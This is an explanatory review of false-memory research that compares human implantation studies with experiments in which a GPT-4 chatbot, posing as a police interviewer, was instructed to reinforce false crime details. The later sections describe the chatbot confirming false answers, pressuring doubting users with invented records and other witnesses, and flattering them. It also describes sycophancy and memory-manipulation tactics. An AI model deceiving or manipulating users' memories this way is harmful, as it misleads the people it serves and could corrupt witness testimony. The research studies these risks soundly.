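# Can conversational AI implant false memories, and who is most susceptible?

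## What a false memory is and how researchers measure one

A false memory is a recollection of something that did not happen, or that happened differently. For example, a witness may remember a weapon that nobody carried, or an adult may remember a childhood accident that never took place. People who report false memories are usually sincere. Brassil, O’Mahony and Greene (2024) point out in *Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect?* that even the rare people who can recall their own lives in extraordinary detail pick up false details in experiments.

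Research on how other people's words cause such errors grew quickly in the 1970s, when the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues showed that misleading information after an event changes what people later report about it. In the early 1990s, people publicly disputed whether some therapists had led patients to remember childhood abuse that had not occurred. Researchers began studying chatbots around 2024. Chatbots ask questions and comment on what users tell them, so they could pass on a false detail in the same ways as a detective or a therapist.

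Suggestion can create false memories because people reconstruct an event when they recall it, combining stored traces with general knowledge, expectations and things they have heard since. This view goes back to the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett. *Cognitive and neural mechanisms underlying false memories* (2023) describes a typical error, in which a person ties a memory to the wrong moment, place or individual. Some researchers regard such errors as a side effect of a useful flexibility, since the ability to take in new information also lets in wrong information. Reconstruction also makes false memories harder to measure, because even accurate memories contain information from other sources, and there is no sharp boundary between a false memory and a true one with mistakes in it.

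### Accepting, believing and recollecting

Suppose a chatbot mentions a thief's hat to a witness, though the thief wore none, and an hour later she agrees that he had one. She may have accepted the claim because the chatbot seemed to know. She may believe it, as she believes things she has read in a newspaper. Or she may recollect the hat and picture its brim and colour. Only the last is a false memory in the full sense, but she could answer "yes" in all three cases when asked whether the thief wore a hat.

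Psychologists have focused most on the difference between belief and recollection. *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* (2023) defines belief as trust that an event occurred and recollection as re-experiencing it, with vivid images. People believe they were born, for example, but don't recollect it. People can also recollect an event they no longer believe happened, which researchers call a nonbelieved memory. The psychologist Jean Piaget kept a vivid image of a kidnapping attempt from his childhood long after he learned that his nanny had made the story up. Such memories are an exception to the usual nested order described in *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* (Clark, Nash and colleagues, 2012). People normally believe what they remember and find what they believe plausible, but they don't believe everything they find plausible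 or remember everything they believe.

An event's plausibility strongly predicts whether people believe it happened but only weakly predicts whether they recollect it, while sensory and emotional detail strongly predicts recollection and only weakly predicts belief. Brewin and Andrews (2016), in *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, cite experiments in which researchers told people that a certain event, such as receiving an enema, had been common when they were children. Participants became more likely to think the event had happened to them, but they did not start to remember it. People also give up a belief more easily than a recollection when someone contradicts it, according to *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust* (2025).

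People say "I remember" both when they recollect an event and when they only believe it happened. In one Dutch study that Brewin and Andrews describe, two-thirds of participants seemed to report memories of film footage of a politician's assassination, although no such footage exists. When the researchers questioned them more closely, 80% of those statements turned out to express beliefs. Brewin and Andrews therefore call a memory "full" only if the person has a recollective experience and is confident that it is accurate. Without that confidence, they call the memory partial.

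### Why suggestion works

The best-known explanation concerns source monitoring, which means working out where a remembered detail came from, such as the event itself, a conversation or imagination. An everyday example, from the encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*, is deciding whether one took one's medication or only thought about taking it. People have to infer the source because it isn't stored as part of the memory. Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Unringing the bell*, describe two checks: whether the detail fits what the person knows of their past, and whether it feels like a real memory. A witness who saw a thief with a spanner and later read about a screwdriver may recall the screwdriver clearly and believe she saw it.

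If this is the main mechanism, conversations are riskiest when they help a person picture the false detail. A chatbot that describes the hat supplies the kind of imagery that people later mistake for something they saw. Asking the witness whether she saw the hat or only heard about it should also reduce the error.

Another explanation is that the original memory was weak. On this view, the witness often never took in the detail, such as what the thief's head looked like, and the suggestion fills the gap. Brassil and colleagues report that people accept more misinformation when their attention was divided during the event or the scene was visually demanding. According to fuzzy-trace theory, people store both an exact record of what they saw and a gist, such as "he was carrying a tool". A suggested screwdriver contradicts the exact record of a spanner but fits the gist. In a conversation, the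 topic should therefore matter more than the speaker. Misleading questions about details at the edge of the scene should distort memory whoever asks them, but they should mostly fail if the witness saw the detail well.

To resist a false detail, even a person with a decent memory has to notice that it conflicts with what they saw. Tousignant, Hall and Loftus (1986), in *Discrepancy detection and vulnerability to misleading postevent information*, tested this idea in four experiments with 570 participants. In the first, 180 students watched slides of a wallet theft and then read an account of it on a computer, pressing the space bar for each new sentence so that the program could time them. Half the students got an account with false details, such as a restaurant sign where the slides had shown a tavern sign. Those who read more slowly resisted the false details better. The reason may simply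 be that careful people read slowly, so in later experiments the researchers told participants how fast to read. Those told to read slowly noticed more discrepancies and adopted fewer errors.

The phrasing of a question also affects whether people report a false detail. Tousignant and colleagues recall earlier work by Loftus with leading questions, which take an unestablished or false detail for granted. People were more likely to report a nonexistent moustache after being asked whether the tall intruder with a moustache had said anything than after being asked about the moustache's colour. People are less likely to check a detail mentioned in passing than one the question is about. So a quick, fluent exchange should be riskier than a slow one, and written chat, where users can stop and reread, might be safer than speech.

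This does not fit easily with source monitoring. A chatbot that dwells on a false detail gives the user more imagery to confuse with perception, but it also draws attention to the detail and gives the user a reason to check it. Both could be true if the effect depends on timing. Elaboration may help users catch the error before they agree to it, but strengthen the error afterward. An experiment could test this by varying only when the chatbot elaborates.

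Last, people may go along with a suggestion because they don't want to contradict an interviewer or because they assume that the interviewer has better information. Confirmatory feedback, in which an interviewer tells a person that an answer was right whether or not it was, adds to the pressure. If compliance alone explained false answers, they would come without any imagery, depend on the speaker's standing, and fade when people answered in private. A chatbot could reduce compliance because the user has nobody to offend, or increase it because the user may suppose that the program has seen the records.

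These explanations can all be true at once, and some evidence helps show how much each contributes. Warnings reduce the reporting of false details even when they come after the misinformation, as *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* (2026) recounts. A warning that late can make people check their sources more carefully or feel freer to disagree, but it cannot change how well they saw the event or how carefully they read the misleading account. At least part of the misinformation effect must therefore arise when people answer. This does not show that the original memory is intact, since a warned witness may just reject the suggested answer and guess.

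### The three standard procedures

Most of the evidence on witnesses comes from one procedure. In this procedure, participants watch an event, usually on film or slides, then receive wrong information about some of its details through a written account or leading questions, and finally take a memory test. The misinformation effect is the drop in the accuracy of a person's memory of the event after they receive the wrong information. To measure it, researchers need to compare memory for those details with memory for comparable details they gave no wrong information about, or with the memory of a comparable group that received none.

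In an implantation study, researchers suggest a whole invented event from a person's past and check whether the person comes to remember it. Greene and colleagues worked with 123 adults and a relative of each, almost always the mother. They used what the relative told them about family shopping trips to write a story in which the participant got lost in a shop at age five. They put the story among three true childhood events, asked participants to write down what they remembered of all four, and then held two video interviews one to two weeks apart, in which a friendly interviewer kept pressing for more detail.

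The third procedure, the Deese–Roediger–McDermott (DRM) task, involves no suggestion. Participants study a list of related words such as "bed", "tired" and "wake", and many later claim to have studied "sleep", which was not on the list. The usual explanation is that the studied words activate the missing one, and people then fail to work out why it feels familiar. *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes* (2026) notes that in some conditions people recognise the missing word as often as the words they studied. Coburn, Dogra and colleagues (2021), in *The Trajectory of Targets and Critical Lures in the Deese/Roediger–McDermott Paradigm*, stress how easily the error arises without misinformation.

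Brassil and colleagues report that the three kinds of error correlate only very weakly, so someone who makes errors on the word lists is not necessarily easy for an interviewer to mislead. A chatbot that asks about a crime the user has witnessed comes closest to the first procedure, and one that discusses the user's childhood comes closest to an implantation study. Researchers can learn little about either situation from the DRM task.

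### How scoring changes the result

In the example of the thief without a hat, suppose ten hypothetical witnesses talk to a chatbot that mentions his hat. Each then rates the statement "the thief wore a hat" from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes), and their ratings are 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7. From these same ratings, a researcher who counts everything above the midpoint of 4 as a false memory finds four, a rate of 40%, while a researcher who requires at least a 6 finds two, a rate of 20%.

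Real studies make the same choice. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested a chatbot as a crime interviewer. They counted every rating above 4 as a false memory and used the distance above 4 as the measure of confidence, so a single rating supplied both results. Average ratings can also mislead. Brewin and Andrews found that in studies where people imagine an invented event or get false feedback about their childhood, belief in the event rises only slightly, and participants still think it unlikely to have happened. A statistically significant increase can therefore leave ratings closer to "definitely did not happen" than to "definitely did happen".

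The format of the test also affects the result. If the ten witnesses had to choose between "hat" and "no hat", the two who answered 4 would have to guess, and one of them might well pick the hat, which would raise the rate to 50%. With a yes/no question, some people say yes to almost anything, so a researcher must also ask about other absent details to distinguish them from people who accepted the suggestion.

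Two-choice tests also caused a long argument about what the misinformation effect is. Some students may never have noticed the tavern sign in the slides. If they read a neutral account, they will guess, and about half will be right. If they read about a restaurant sign, they will choose the restaurant and score worse, even though they had no memory of the tavern sign to change. In 1985 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza proposed a modified test that offers the original answer and a new one, but not the suggested one. If misled people do as well as everyone else on this test, the suggestion has not damaged the original memory. In court, though, a misled witness would still say "restaurant" whether or not the original memory was damaged.

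People also make errors without being misled. In the first experiment by Tousignant and colleagues, misled students chose the wrong alternative 44% of the time, compared with 29% for students given the neutral account. The misinformation accounts for the difference of 15 percentage points. Chan and colleagues' untreated control group gave answers that counted as false memories on 10.8% of the critical questions.

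Participants may also work out what the experimenter wants and supply it. Researchers use cover stories to guard against this. Tousignant and colleagues, for example, told their students that they were judging a graduate student's writing. When Greene and colleagues asked participants afterwards, 17% of those who answered said they had definitely or probably exaggerated or gone along with the interviewer. That figure relies on self-report, and people may not like to admit doing this.

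Scoring matters most in implantation studies, because someone has to judge free speech. The 123 people in Greene and colleagues' study have by now produced at least four different rates:

| Who counts | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Anyone who said they remembered the event or believed it happened | about 66% |
| Anyone whose account the researchers coded as a full or partial memory | 35% |
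| Anyone who answered yes when asked whether they remembered it | 13.8% |
| Only those left after a stricter reanalysis | 4% |

The last figure comes from a reanalysis by Andrews and Brewin, which Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025) discuss with approval in *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?* Andrews and Brewin required participants to recall core details of the story, considered participants' own judgments, and removed people who might have been describing a similar event that really happened to them. Szojka and colleagues also note that the coders on both teams did not agree very well. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the lowest values were 0.60 for the original coding and 0.49 for the reanalysis, below the usual standard of 0.7 or 0.8.

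Wade and colleagues (2025), in *Still Lost in the Mall*, reject the 4% figure. They argue that memory is reconstructive, so a false memory should contain some real experience, and a rule that excludes such mixtures will exclude genuine cases. That seems right, but it does not justify the 35% figure, since some of those participants may really have been lost somewhere else. The 13.8% figure is probably closest to what most people mean by remembering, although it rests on a single yes-or-no answer.

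Which rate to use depends on the harm. Greene and colleagues point to strong evidence that what people do depends more on whether they believe an event happened than on whether they remember it. The 66% is therefore the more relevant rate if the worry is that a chatbot will change a user's behaviour. A court hearing a witness describe what she saw has more reason to care about recollection.

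## Experiments in which people planted false memories

Studies of human interviewers provide a benchmark for chatbots. Researchers first used words to change what people reported about a film or a set of slides. Later, they tried to make people remember a whole childhood event that never happened. Psychologists still disagree about how often these later attempts succeeded.

### Misleading questions about an accident

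Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed people films of car accidents and asked some of them how fast the cars were going when they smashed into each other. For others, the question used "collided", "bumped", "hit" or "contacted" instead of "smashed". The average estimate was 40.8 mph with "smashed" and 31.8 mph with "contacted", according to the revision site Save My Exams.

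A higher estimate does not show that anyone remembered the crash differently, because speed is hard to judge from a film and an unsure person may take the verb as a hint. The second experiment is more informative. Simply Psychology's *Loftus and Palmer (1974)* describes three groups of 50 people: one was asked about speed with the verb "smashed", one with "hit", and one was not asked about speed. A week later, without seeing the film again, they answered ten more questions, including whether they had seen any broken glass. The film showed none, but the "smashed" group was more than twice as likely to report it, according to the course site 1cademy. Nobody had told them there was glass. They seem to have inferred it from the idea of a violent crash, so an interviewer can produce a false detail without stating it.

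In *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978) gave people the wrong detail directly. Across five experiments and a pilot study, 1,242 people watched slides of a car accident involving a pedestrian. In the best-known version, the slides showed a stop sign. The researchers later mentioned a yield sign to some participants and gave others correct or irrelevant information. Everyone then took a recognition test. The misled participants were less accurate, both when choosing between the two signs and when answering yes/no questions.

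Wiechert and colleagues successfully replicated this result in 2025, according to *Semantic integration of verbal information into a visual memory*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications. Misled participants again reported the correct sign less often than controls.

### The lost-in-the-mall study

In both experiments people had watched an accident, and the researchers altered only part of their memory of it. The dispute about therapy in the 1990s concerned memories of entire events. Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell tested whether suggestion could produce such memories in a 1995 study. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025) describes that study in detail.

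The procedure was nearly the same as in the later study of 123 adults, described above. For each of the 24 participants, a parent or adult sibling supplied real stories from when the participant was four to six and confirmed that the participant had not been lost in a mall at around age five. In every false story, the child gets lost in a mall or department store for a long time, an elderly woman finds the child crying, and the child returns to the family.

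Participants received the stories in a booklet by post and wrote down what they remembered. A researcher then interviewed them twice, by phone or in person, and they rated the clarity of each memory. At the end they learned that one story was false and tried to pick it out.

Six of the 24 participants (25%) reported a full or partial memory of getting lost. In a sample this small, one person more or less changes the rate by about four percentage points. Loftus and Pickrell offered the study only as proof that false memories can be implanted, and did not estimate how many people it would work on.

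In *Lost in the mall again*, Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023) repeated the lost-in-the-mall study in Ireland with 123 adults. They excluded another 63 people, a third of everyone who started, because a relative said they might really have got lost in a shop. Getting lost in a shop is evidently common, and some relatives of the other 123 may have forgotten a real incident.

One participant read a story about running ahead to the sweets aisle at age five, losing sight of their mother and crying until an elderly lady helped. In the interviews, the researchers asked open questions rather than reading the story out and, when participants got stuck, encouraged them with lines such as "Think about it a bit more, it might come back to you". If that failed, they offered a fragment of the story, for example by saying they thought the participant's sister had been there.

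Coders found a false memory in 15% of participants at the booklet stage, 19% at the first interview and 35% at the second. By then 10 people had a full memory and 33 had a partial one. One participant, who recalled nothing in the first interview, later described running down some stairs into a shop and meeting a grey-haired woman in a navy skirt. Reports of true events also rose, from 75% to 87%, so the same encouragement may have brought out more memories of both kinds.

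The false memories were weaker than the true ones. Among people who had a false memory, its clarity averaged 3.2 out of 10, compared with 6.1 for true events. These people were also less willing to testify in court about the false event (3.5 out of 10) than about true ones (6.7). When the researchers revealed that one story was false, 85% of all participants correctly identified it. They may have done so partly by elimination, since many of the true stories were ones their families often told.

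The interviews added fewer memories than the rise from 15% to 35% suggests. Of the 105 people who reported no memory in the booklet, only nine said at the end that they remembered the event. Of the 18 who did report one, eight still said so at the end and ten no longer did.

Murphy and colleagues also gave extracts from the interviews to 1,006 mock jurors, without warning them that some of the memories might be false. When the speaker claimed to remember getting lost, 70% of jurors believed it had happened. When the speaker neither remembered nor believed it, 58% of jurors still believed it had happened. The jurors apparently believed most of what they read, whatever the quality of the memory. Szojka and colleagues object that a real trial would include cross-examination and instructions about credibility, which might make jurors more careful.

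### How often implantation works, and when

Published rates of false memory in healthy young adults range from 0% to 65%. In the study that found 0%, siblings, instead of trained researchers, suggested to participants that they had received an enema as a child. Averaging these rates would make little sense because research teams also defined a false memory differently. Some accepted a participant's statement that they remembered the event, while others required new details or a high enough self-rating.

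In *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies*, Scoboria, Wade and colleagues (2016) obtained transcripts of the final interviews with 423 people from eight studies and had new raters score them all using the same scheme. The suggested events included a hot-air balloon ride, a spilled punch bowl at a wedding and trouble with a teacher.

Under this scheme, a person had a partial false memory if they accepted the event at least moderately, described some mental image of it and added some detail of their own. A full memory required a moderate amount of imagery and added detail, and a robust memory also required strong acceptance. Anyone who denied remembering the event at the end did not count as having a false memory, however vivid their description.

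| Outcome | Share of the 423 people |
|---|---|
| Robust false memory | 11.1% |
| Full false memory | 10.8% |
| Partial false memory | 8.5% |
| Accepted the event to some degree, without a memory | 23.0% |
| Described it vividly but denied remembering it | 10.4% |
| Showed neither acceptance nor memory | 36.2% |

The three kinds of false memory add up to 30.4%. This is an average over many conditions, including some in which the researchers expected few false memories, so it is not an upper limit. Almost all the participants were young university students. Scoboria and colleagues could not include four older studies because the transcripts no longer existed. Those studies had used their own criteria and reported a higher average of 39.5%.

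When the suggestion contained personal details, such as the name of the participant's actual teacher, 39.6% of participants formed a false memory, compared with 24.0% when it did not. When the researchers guided participants through imagining the event, 37.3% formed one, compared with 19.0% without this guidance.

False memories were less common with doctored photographs (25.9%) than without them (33.6%), perhaps because a photograph leaves people less to imagine. However, every doctored photograph in these studies showed a balloon ride, so the event may explain the difference.

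False memories were most common when the procedure combined personal details with guided imagination and used no doctored photograph. Of the 89 people who received this combination, 46.1% formed false memories, compared with 26.3% of everyone else. Only three studies used it, and they differed from the others in further ways. The 46.1% rate is therefore a good indication of how often a strong procedure can produce false memories in students, but not of how much each part of the procedure contributed.

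More people believed the suggested event had happened than remembered it. In two of the studies, 116 people rated from 1 to 8 how strongly they believed it had happened. Half gave a rating above the midpoint, and 28% gave the maximum. Average belief did not differ reliably between people with robust false memories and people with none. The suggestion seems to have convinced many people that the event happened without producing a memory of it.

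### False memories of committing a crime

In 2015 the psychologists Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter reported a much higher rate for more serious events. According to Drouin and colleagues, Shaw and Porter interviewed 60 students three times, about a week apart. Each student discussed one true and one false event from when they were 11 to 14 years old. For some, the false event was a theft, an assault or an assault with a weapon that led to police contact. For others, it was an injury, a dog attack or the loss of a large sum of money.

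The interviewers used tactics that researchers have linked to false confessions. They left long pauses, implied that they knew more than they were saying and presented supposedly indisputable evidence. They also asked students to picture the scene. Shaw and Porter judged that 70% of the students in the crime group had formed a rich false memory by the third interview, and some described the police officers.

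Kimberley Wade, Maryanne Garry and Kathy Pezdek disputed this in 2018, arguing that Shaw and Porter had not separated students who remembered the crime from students who only believed they had committed it. When they recoded the data with two existing schemes that make this distinction, including the one from the mega-analysis, the rate fell to between 26% and 30%. Shaw replied the same year that people are best placed to define their own memories.

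The recoded figure is better for comparisons with other implantation studies. It is close to the 30.4% in the mega-analysis, so there is no sign that false memories of crimes are unusually easy to implant. The higher figure may still be relevant to police interviews, because a suspect who comes to believe they committed a crime might confess without remembering it.

Other people may not notice that such accounts are false. In *Do False Memories Look Real?* (Shaw, 2020), 124 observers watched videos of participants from the earlier experiment, each describing one true and one false event. They did no better than chance at identifying the false memories, and were right 53% of the time for the false crimes.

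### The dispute over how common full memories are

In 2016, Brewin and Andrews objected to claims in textbooks and articles that false childhood memories are easy to create, in one case "almost trivially easy". In the implantation studies they reviewed, an average of 47% of participants had some experience of remembering the false event, but only 15% had what was likely a full memory.

Scoboria and colleagues replied that a single average hides how much the rate depends on the procedure, and that 15% is not a universal limit. They are right, but the two reviews' estimates are closer than they seem. The 30.4% in the mega-analysis includes partial memories. Without those, the rate is about 22%, and some of the remaining gap may arise because Brewin and Andrews required people to be confident in their memory.

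The argument resumed when Murphy and colleagues made their data public. Andrews and Brewin reanalysed the transcripts, as they explain in Scientific American's *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought* (2025). They divided the story into six core details: the child's age, getting lost for a long time, crying, the older woman, the reunion and the particular shop. They then counted how many each participant explicitly recalled.

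Nobody recalled all six details of the story. Szojka and colleagues give the average as 1.47 among the 43 people the original coders judged to have a false memory. Among these, 20% of those judged to have a full memory and 60% of those judged to have a partial one did not explicitly recall getting lost. About half of the 43 also described a real experience that resembled the story. One said that "me getting lost in the shop was a regular occurrence". Andrews and Brewin concluded that only five people, or 4% of all participants, could reasonably count as having a false memory. Royal Holloway's *New research interrogates implanting and judgements of false memory* (2025) presents this as evidence that false memories are much harder to implant than researchers and expert witnesses had claimed.

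The count of core details is the weaker part of this argument. People rarely remember every detail of true childhood events either, so 1.47 out of six is hard to interpret without a similar count for the true stories. Requiring explicit recall is also a strict test. Murphy and colleagues describe a partial memory in which the participant recalled only that the elderly lady was nice and that it was a relief to see their mother again. The participant didn't mention getting lost, but the relief makes sense only if they had been lost.

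The point about real experiences is more serious. Murphy and colleagues had checked for them by looking for people who reported the memory in the booklet, at the end of the second interview and after learning that the story was false. They found three, and excluding them lowers the rate only from 35% to 33%. But this check misses anyone who had a vague memory of a different incident, or who remembered a real one only after prompting. A control group of similar people could help. Researchers could ask them whether they had ever got lost in a certain shop, without giving them any story from a relative, and measure how many such reports appear without suggestion.

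Two replies appeared in 2025. *Still Lost in the Mall* defends counting mixtures of real and suggested material as false memories, and argues that even a low rate can matter in practice. Murphy and Greene (2025), in *Who Got Lost in the Mall?*, address the difficulty of counting and classifying false memories.

Both sides now accept that implantation can happen. Szojka and colleagues, who largely support Andrews and Brewin, give a confident "yes" when asked whether the original finding replicates. It is still unsettled which reports should count as memories and whether the rates apply outside the laboratory. In October 2025 Drouin and colleagues described the debate as ongoing and urged expert witnesses to learn about both the replication and the reanalysis.

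The second question matters most in court, where defence lawyers have cited the mall study to challenge people who report sexual abuse. Wade and colleagues suggest that laboratory rates may underestimate the risk in real cases, which can involve stronger influences. Szojka and colleagues expect laboratory rates to overestimate the risk for child abuse, because children who haven't experienced it have no ready script for it and those who have are often reluctant to talk. Both views are plausible for different cases, since months of suggestive therapy are very different from a child's first interview by a trained professional. A rate measured in students who discussed a shopping trip is not enough to confirm either view.

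Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists implant false beliefs to understand how human memory fails*, reports on a study in which people were much more likely to form false beliefs about highly plausible events, but only when the researchers led them to believe that the event had happened just once.

### The techniques that did the work

Drouin and colleagues describe a model by Ira Hyman and a colleague of how a suggestion becomes a memory. In this model, a person has to accept that the event could have happened, construct a story or image of it, and then mistake that story or image for something they experienced. The techniques in these experiments help with different steps.

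People accept a false event more easily when they believe a relative has confirmed it. Participants thought a relative had described the event, and they had no reason to suspect the relative of lying. In the mall studies, they had also just read true stories from the same source. The experiments with imagination or false feedback that Brewin and Andrews reviewed include no such testimony, which may be one reason they raise belief only slightly. But researchers measure outcomes differently in those experiments than in implantation studies, so comparing the two cannot show how much the relative's supposed testimony adds.

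A chatbot usually can't cite a user's relative as a source. But users often tell it about their families, schools and home towns, and it could use those details to make a false suggestion more personal. In the mega-analysis, false memories were more common when the suggestion included personal details.

Guided imagery gives people pictures that they may later mistake for memories. Drouin and colleagues describe a study of 77 students in which Stephen Porter and colleagues tried to plant false memories of serious events, such as an animal attack. When students could not remember the event, the interviewers pressed them, taught them to use guided imagery and told them to think about the event every night. Over three interviews, 26% produced a complete false memory and another 30% a partial one. Most of those who formed one had done so by the second interview.

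Repeated sessions give people time to imagine the event and to forget where the images came from. Reports of false events rose across sessions in several studies:

| Suggested event | Participants | First session | Last session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clown at a party, or a night in hospital | 20 | 0% | 20% |
| Wedding accident, fire sprinklers or rolling car | 51 | 0% | 25.4% |
| Balloon ride, with a doctored photograph | 20 | 35% | 50% |
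| Viking ship ride, with a doctored photograph | 20 | 20% | 40% |
| Getting lost in a shop (Murphy and colleagues) | 123 | 15% | 35% |

Repetition alone probably did not cause the rise in false memories that Murphy and colleagues found. Szojka and colleagues note that people can recall real events accurately over several interviews, and that errors increase when repetition comes with suggestion. The original mall study also had repeated interviews, but its false memory rate stayed about the same. Murphy and colleagues think their rate rose because their interviewers encouraged people to imagine and speculate. If so, someone who discusses the same event with a chatbot several times is at more risk of forming a false memory when the chatbot invites them to picture the event than when it just asks about it again.

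The effect of social pressure is the hardest to estimate because interviewers usually combined it with other techniques. Shaw and Porter used much harsher tactics than the interviewers in the mall studies, but the false memory rate in their crime group was typical when other researchers coded the responses in the usual way. The added pressure may have produced belief or compliance but few extra memories. Or it may have compensated for an implausible event, since most students would find it harder to accept that they had committed an assault than that they had got lost in a shop.

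## Experiments in which a chatbot suggested false details

Chatbots make it easier to separate the techniques that human interviewers combine. Researchers can program one chatbot to ask a misleading question and another to ask the same question and then comment on the answer. A team at the MIT Media Lab, working with Elizabeth Loftus, has run two experiments of this kind. In one, a chatbot interviewed people about a filmed robbery, and in the other, a chatbot talked with people about an article they had just read.

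### A robbery and an AI police interviewer

Chan and colleagues recruited 200 English-speaking adults through the online recruitment platform Prolific and randomly assigned 50 to each of four groups. As a cover story, they told participants that the study was about the effects of viewing video coverage of a crime. Everyone watched two and a half minutes of silent security-camera footage of an armed robbery at a supermarket, which they could not pause. They then rated their mood and played Pac-Man for two and a half minutes.

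The control group had no interview. The survey group answered 25 yes/no questions, five of them leading, on an online form. The third group answered the same questions in a chat window, where a pre-scripted chatbot asked them one at a time and never reacted to the answers. The fourth group talked to a generative chatbot, which asked the same questions but used GPT-4 to comment on each answer. The researchers told both chatbot groups that they were talking to an AI police chatbot.

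Each leading question contained a false detail but asked about something else:

| False detail | What the question asked |
|---|---|
| The robbers came by car | Whether there was a security camera where they left the car |
| A robber had a knife | Whether a male customer resisted when the robber brandished it |
| The cash went into a backpack | Whether the robber then tried to steal anything else |
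| A robber wore a brown hoodie | Whether the cashier gave him the money when threatened with a gun |
| A robber had a tattoo | Whether a customer got down on the ground when this robber threatened him |

Loftus had used the same technique to suggest the nonexistent moustache. She told The Atlantic in 2024 that slipping a falsehood into a seemingly unrelated question is one of the most powerful ways to manipulate memory.

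After another short break, everyone answered 25 memory questions on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). Five were directly about the false details, for example whether the person had seen the robbers arrive by car. A week later, 194 of the 200 people answered the same questions again.

### How the chatbot replied

The researchers instructed GPT-4 to reinforce the false details. It had to assess each answer in no more than 60 words. If a user gave the correct answer or accepted a false detail, the model had to say that the answer fitted the evidence. If a user contradicted what the prompt presented as fact, the model had to say that the answer did not fit the evidence or did not match what most people had said. The researchers also encouraged it to add further supporting details.

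One user answered "yes" to the question about the security camera. The chatbot confirmed the answer and repeated that the camera stood where the robbers had dropped off the car, although the robbers had arrived on foot. It added that the camera had probably filmed the car, and possibly the robbers' faces, and praised the user's attention to detail. The user may have meant only that there was a camera, but the chatbot presented the car as fact.

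Another user was unsure whether any of the robbers had a tattoo (none did). The chatbot replied that this answer did not match the records. It said the tattoo might have been hard to notice and that only a small percentage of people had seen it. In the memory test, this user reported seeing a tattoo.

Chan and colleagues consider sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, a critical factor in why the chatbot made people more confident. That may describe the conversation about the car, but in the conversation about the tattoo, the chatbot disagreed with a user who had good reason to doubt, whereas a sycophantic chatbot would have agreed. In both cases GPT-4 had been instructed to mislead, so the experiment measures how a chatbot with that instruction affects memory, not how often ordinary chatbots mislead users.

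### Where the 36.4% comes from

People in the generative chatbot group gave answers that counted as false memories on 36.4% of the critical questions, compared with 10.8% in the control group. The widely repeated claim that the chatbot tripled false memories comes from this comparison. Because each group's treatment built on the previous one's, the difference can be broken into steps.

| Step | Groups compared | Percentage points | Rough 95% range | p-value |
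|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors without an interview | Control group alone | 10.8 | – | – |
| Leading questions | Survey and control | +10.8 | 4 to 17 | 0.006 |
| Chat format | Pre-scripted chatbot and survey | +5.2 | −3 to 14 | 0.59 |
| Generated feedback | Generative and pre-scripted chatbots | +9.6 | 0 to 19 | 0.04 |
| Total | Generative chatbot group | 36.4 | – | – |

The p-values are from the paper and show how surprising each difference would be if the step had no effect. The ranges are simple approximations based on the paper's standard errors.

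The generative chatbot added 25.6 points to the control rate. An ordinary online form with the same leading questions would have produced 10.8 of those points. The chat format added 5.2, which could easily be due to chance. The feedback, the only part that needed a language model, added the remaining 9.6, a little over a third of the increase.

The evidence for those 9.6 points is also weaker than that for the total. Comparing four groups in pairs takes six tests, so researchers adjust the p-values to account for chance findings. The paper names two adjustment methods in different places, and the published values fit the more lenient one, Benjamini–Hochberg. With the stricter Bonferroni method, the p-value for feedback would rise from 0.04 to about 0.20, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. That method may be too strict here, since this was one of only two comparisons the researchers had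 named in advance. But a single result this close to the threshold needs replication.

The steps also changed more than one thing at a time. The control group answered no questions before the test, so the 10.8 points for leading questions include any effect of being questioned at all. A survey with 25 neutral questions would have been a better baseline. The step from survey to chat added a supposed connection to the police as well as a chat window.

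### What feedback may have done

One way the chatbot's feedback could have affected memory is that confirmation may make a guess feel like knowledge. For example, a user who is unsure about the car says yes, and a program that seems to have the police file tells them they are right. Loftus told The Atlantic that positive feedback makes people more likely to accept their own answers, true or false. Chan and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment in which confirmation from a human interviewer increased false memories of details that witnesses had made up.

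The feedback also repeated the false detail. People in the survey and pre-scripted groups read about the car once before the test, but those who talked to the generative chatbot often read about it again in the reply. Chan and colleagues cite earlier research in which repeated suggestions produced more false memories, perhaps because people find it harder to tell where a detail came from when they have met it in several contexts. The reply about the camera described footage of the vehicle and the robbers' faces, which could have helped the user picture a car. The reply also came after the user had answered, when they had less reason to check the detail against memory.

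When users resisted, the chatbot added pressure by citing records and other witnesses. In the tattoo conversation, it also explained why the user might have missed the tattoo. This explanation could matter because not remembering a tattoo is some evidence that there wasn't one, but it is much weaker evidence if the tattoo was easy to miss.

The experiment can't show which of these mattered, because the generative chatbot did all of them. It also can't show whether the feedback worked because a language model wrote it. A pre-scripted chatbot could reply "That is correct, the robbers came by car" to every yes, but the experiment didn't test one that did. If such a chatbot worked as well as GPT-4, the danger would lie in the confirmation, which people could have built into much older software. If GPT-4 worked better, the likely reason would be its ability to respond to what each user had said.

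Someone could partly answer this question with the existing data, since the researchers saved the conversations and say they have published all their data. The analysis would compare users who first accepted a false detail and got confirmation with those who first rejected it and were contradicted. People who reject a detail probably remember the film better, so the comparison would not isolate the effect of confirmation, but it would show how many of the 9.6 points could have come from confirmation.

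### One week later

The generative chatbot group's error rate hardly changed over the following week, but the control group made many more errors than before, so the gap between the two groups narrowed.

| Group | Same day | One week later | Gap to control, same day | Gap to control, one week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% | – | – |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% | 10.8 points | 8.8 points |
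| Pre-scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% | 16.0 points | 8.0 points |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% | 25.6 points | 16.4 points |

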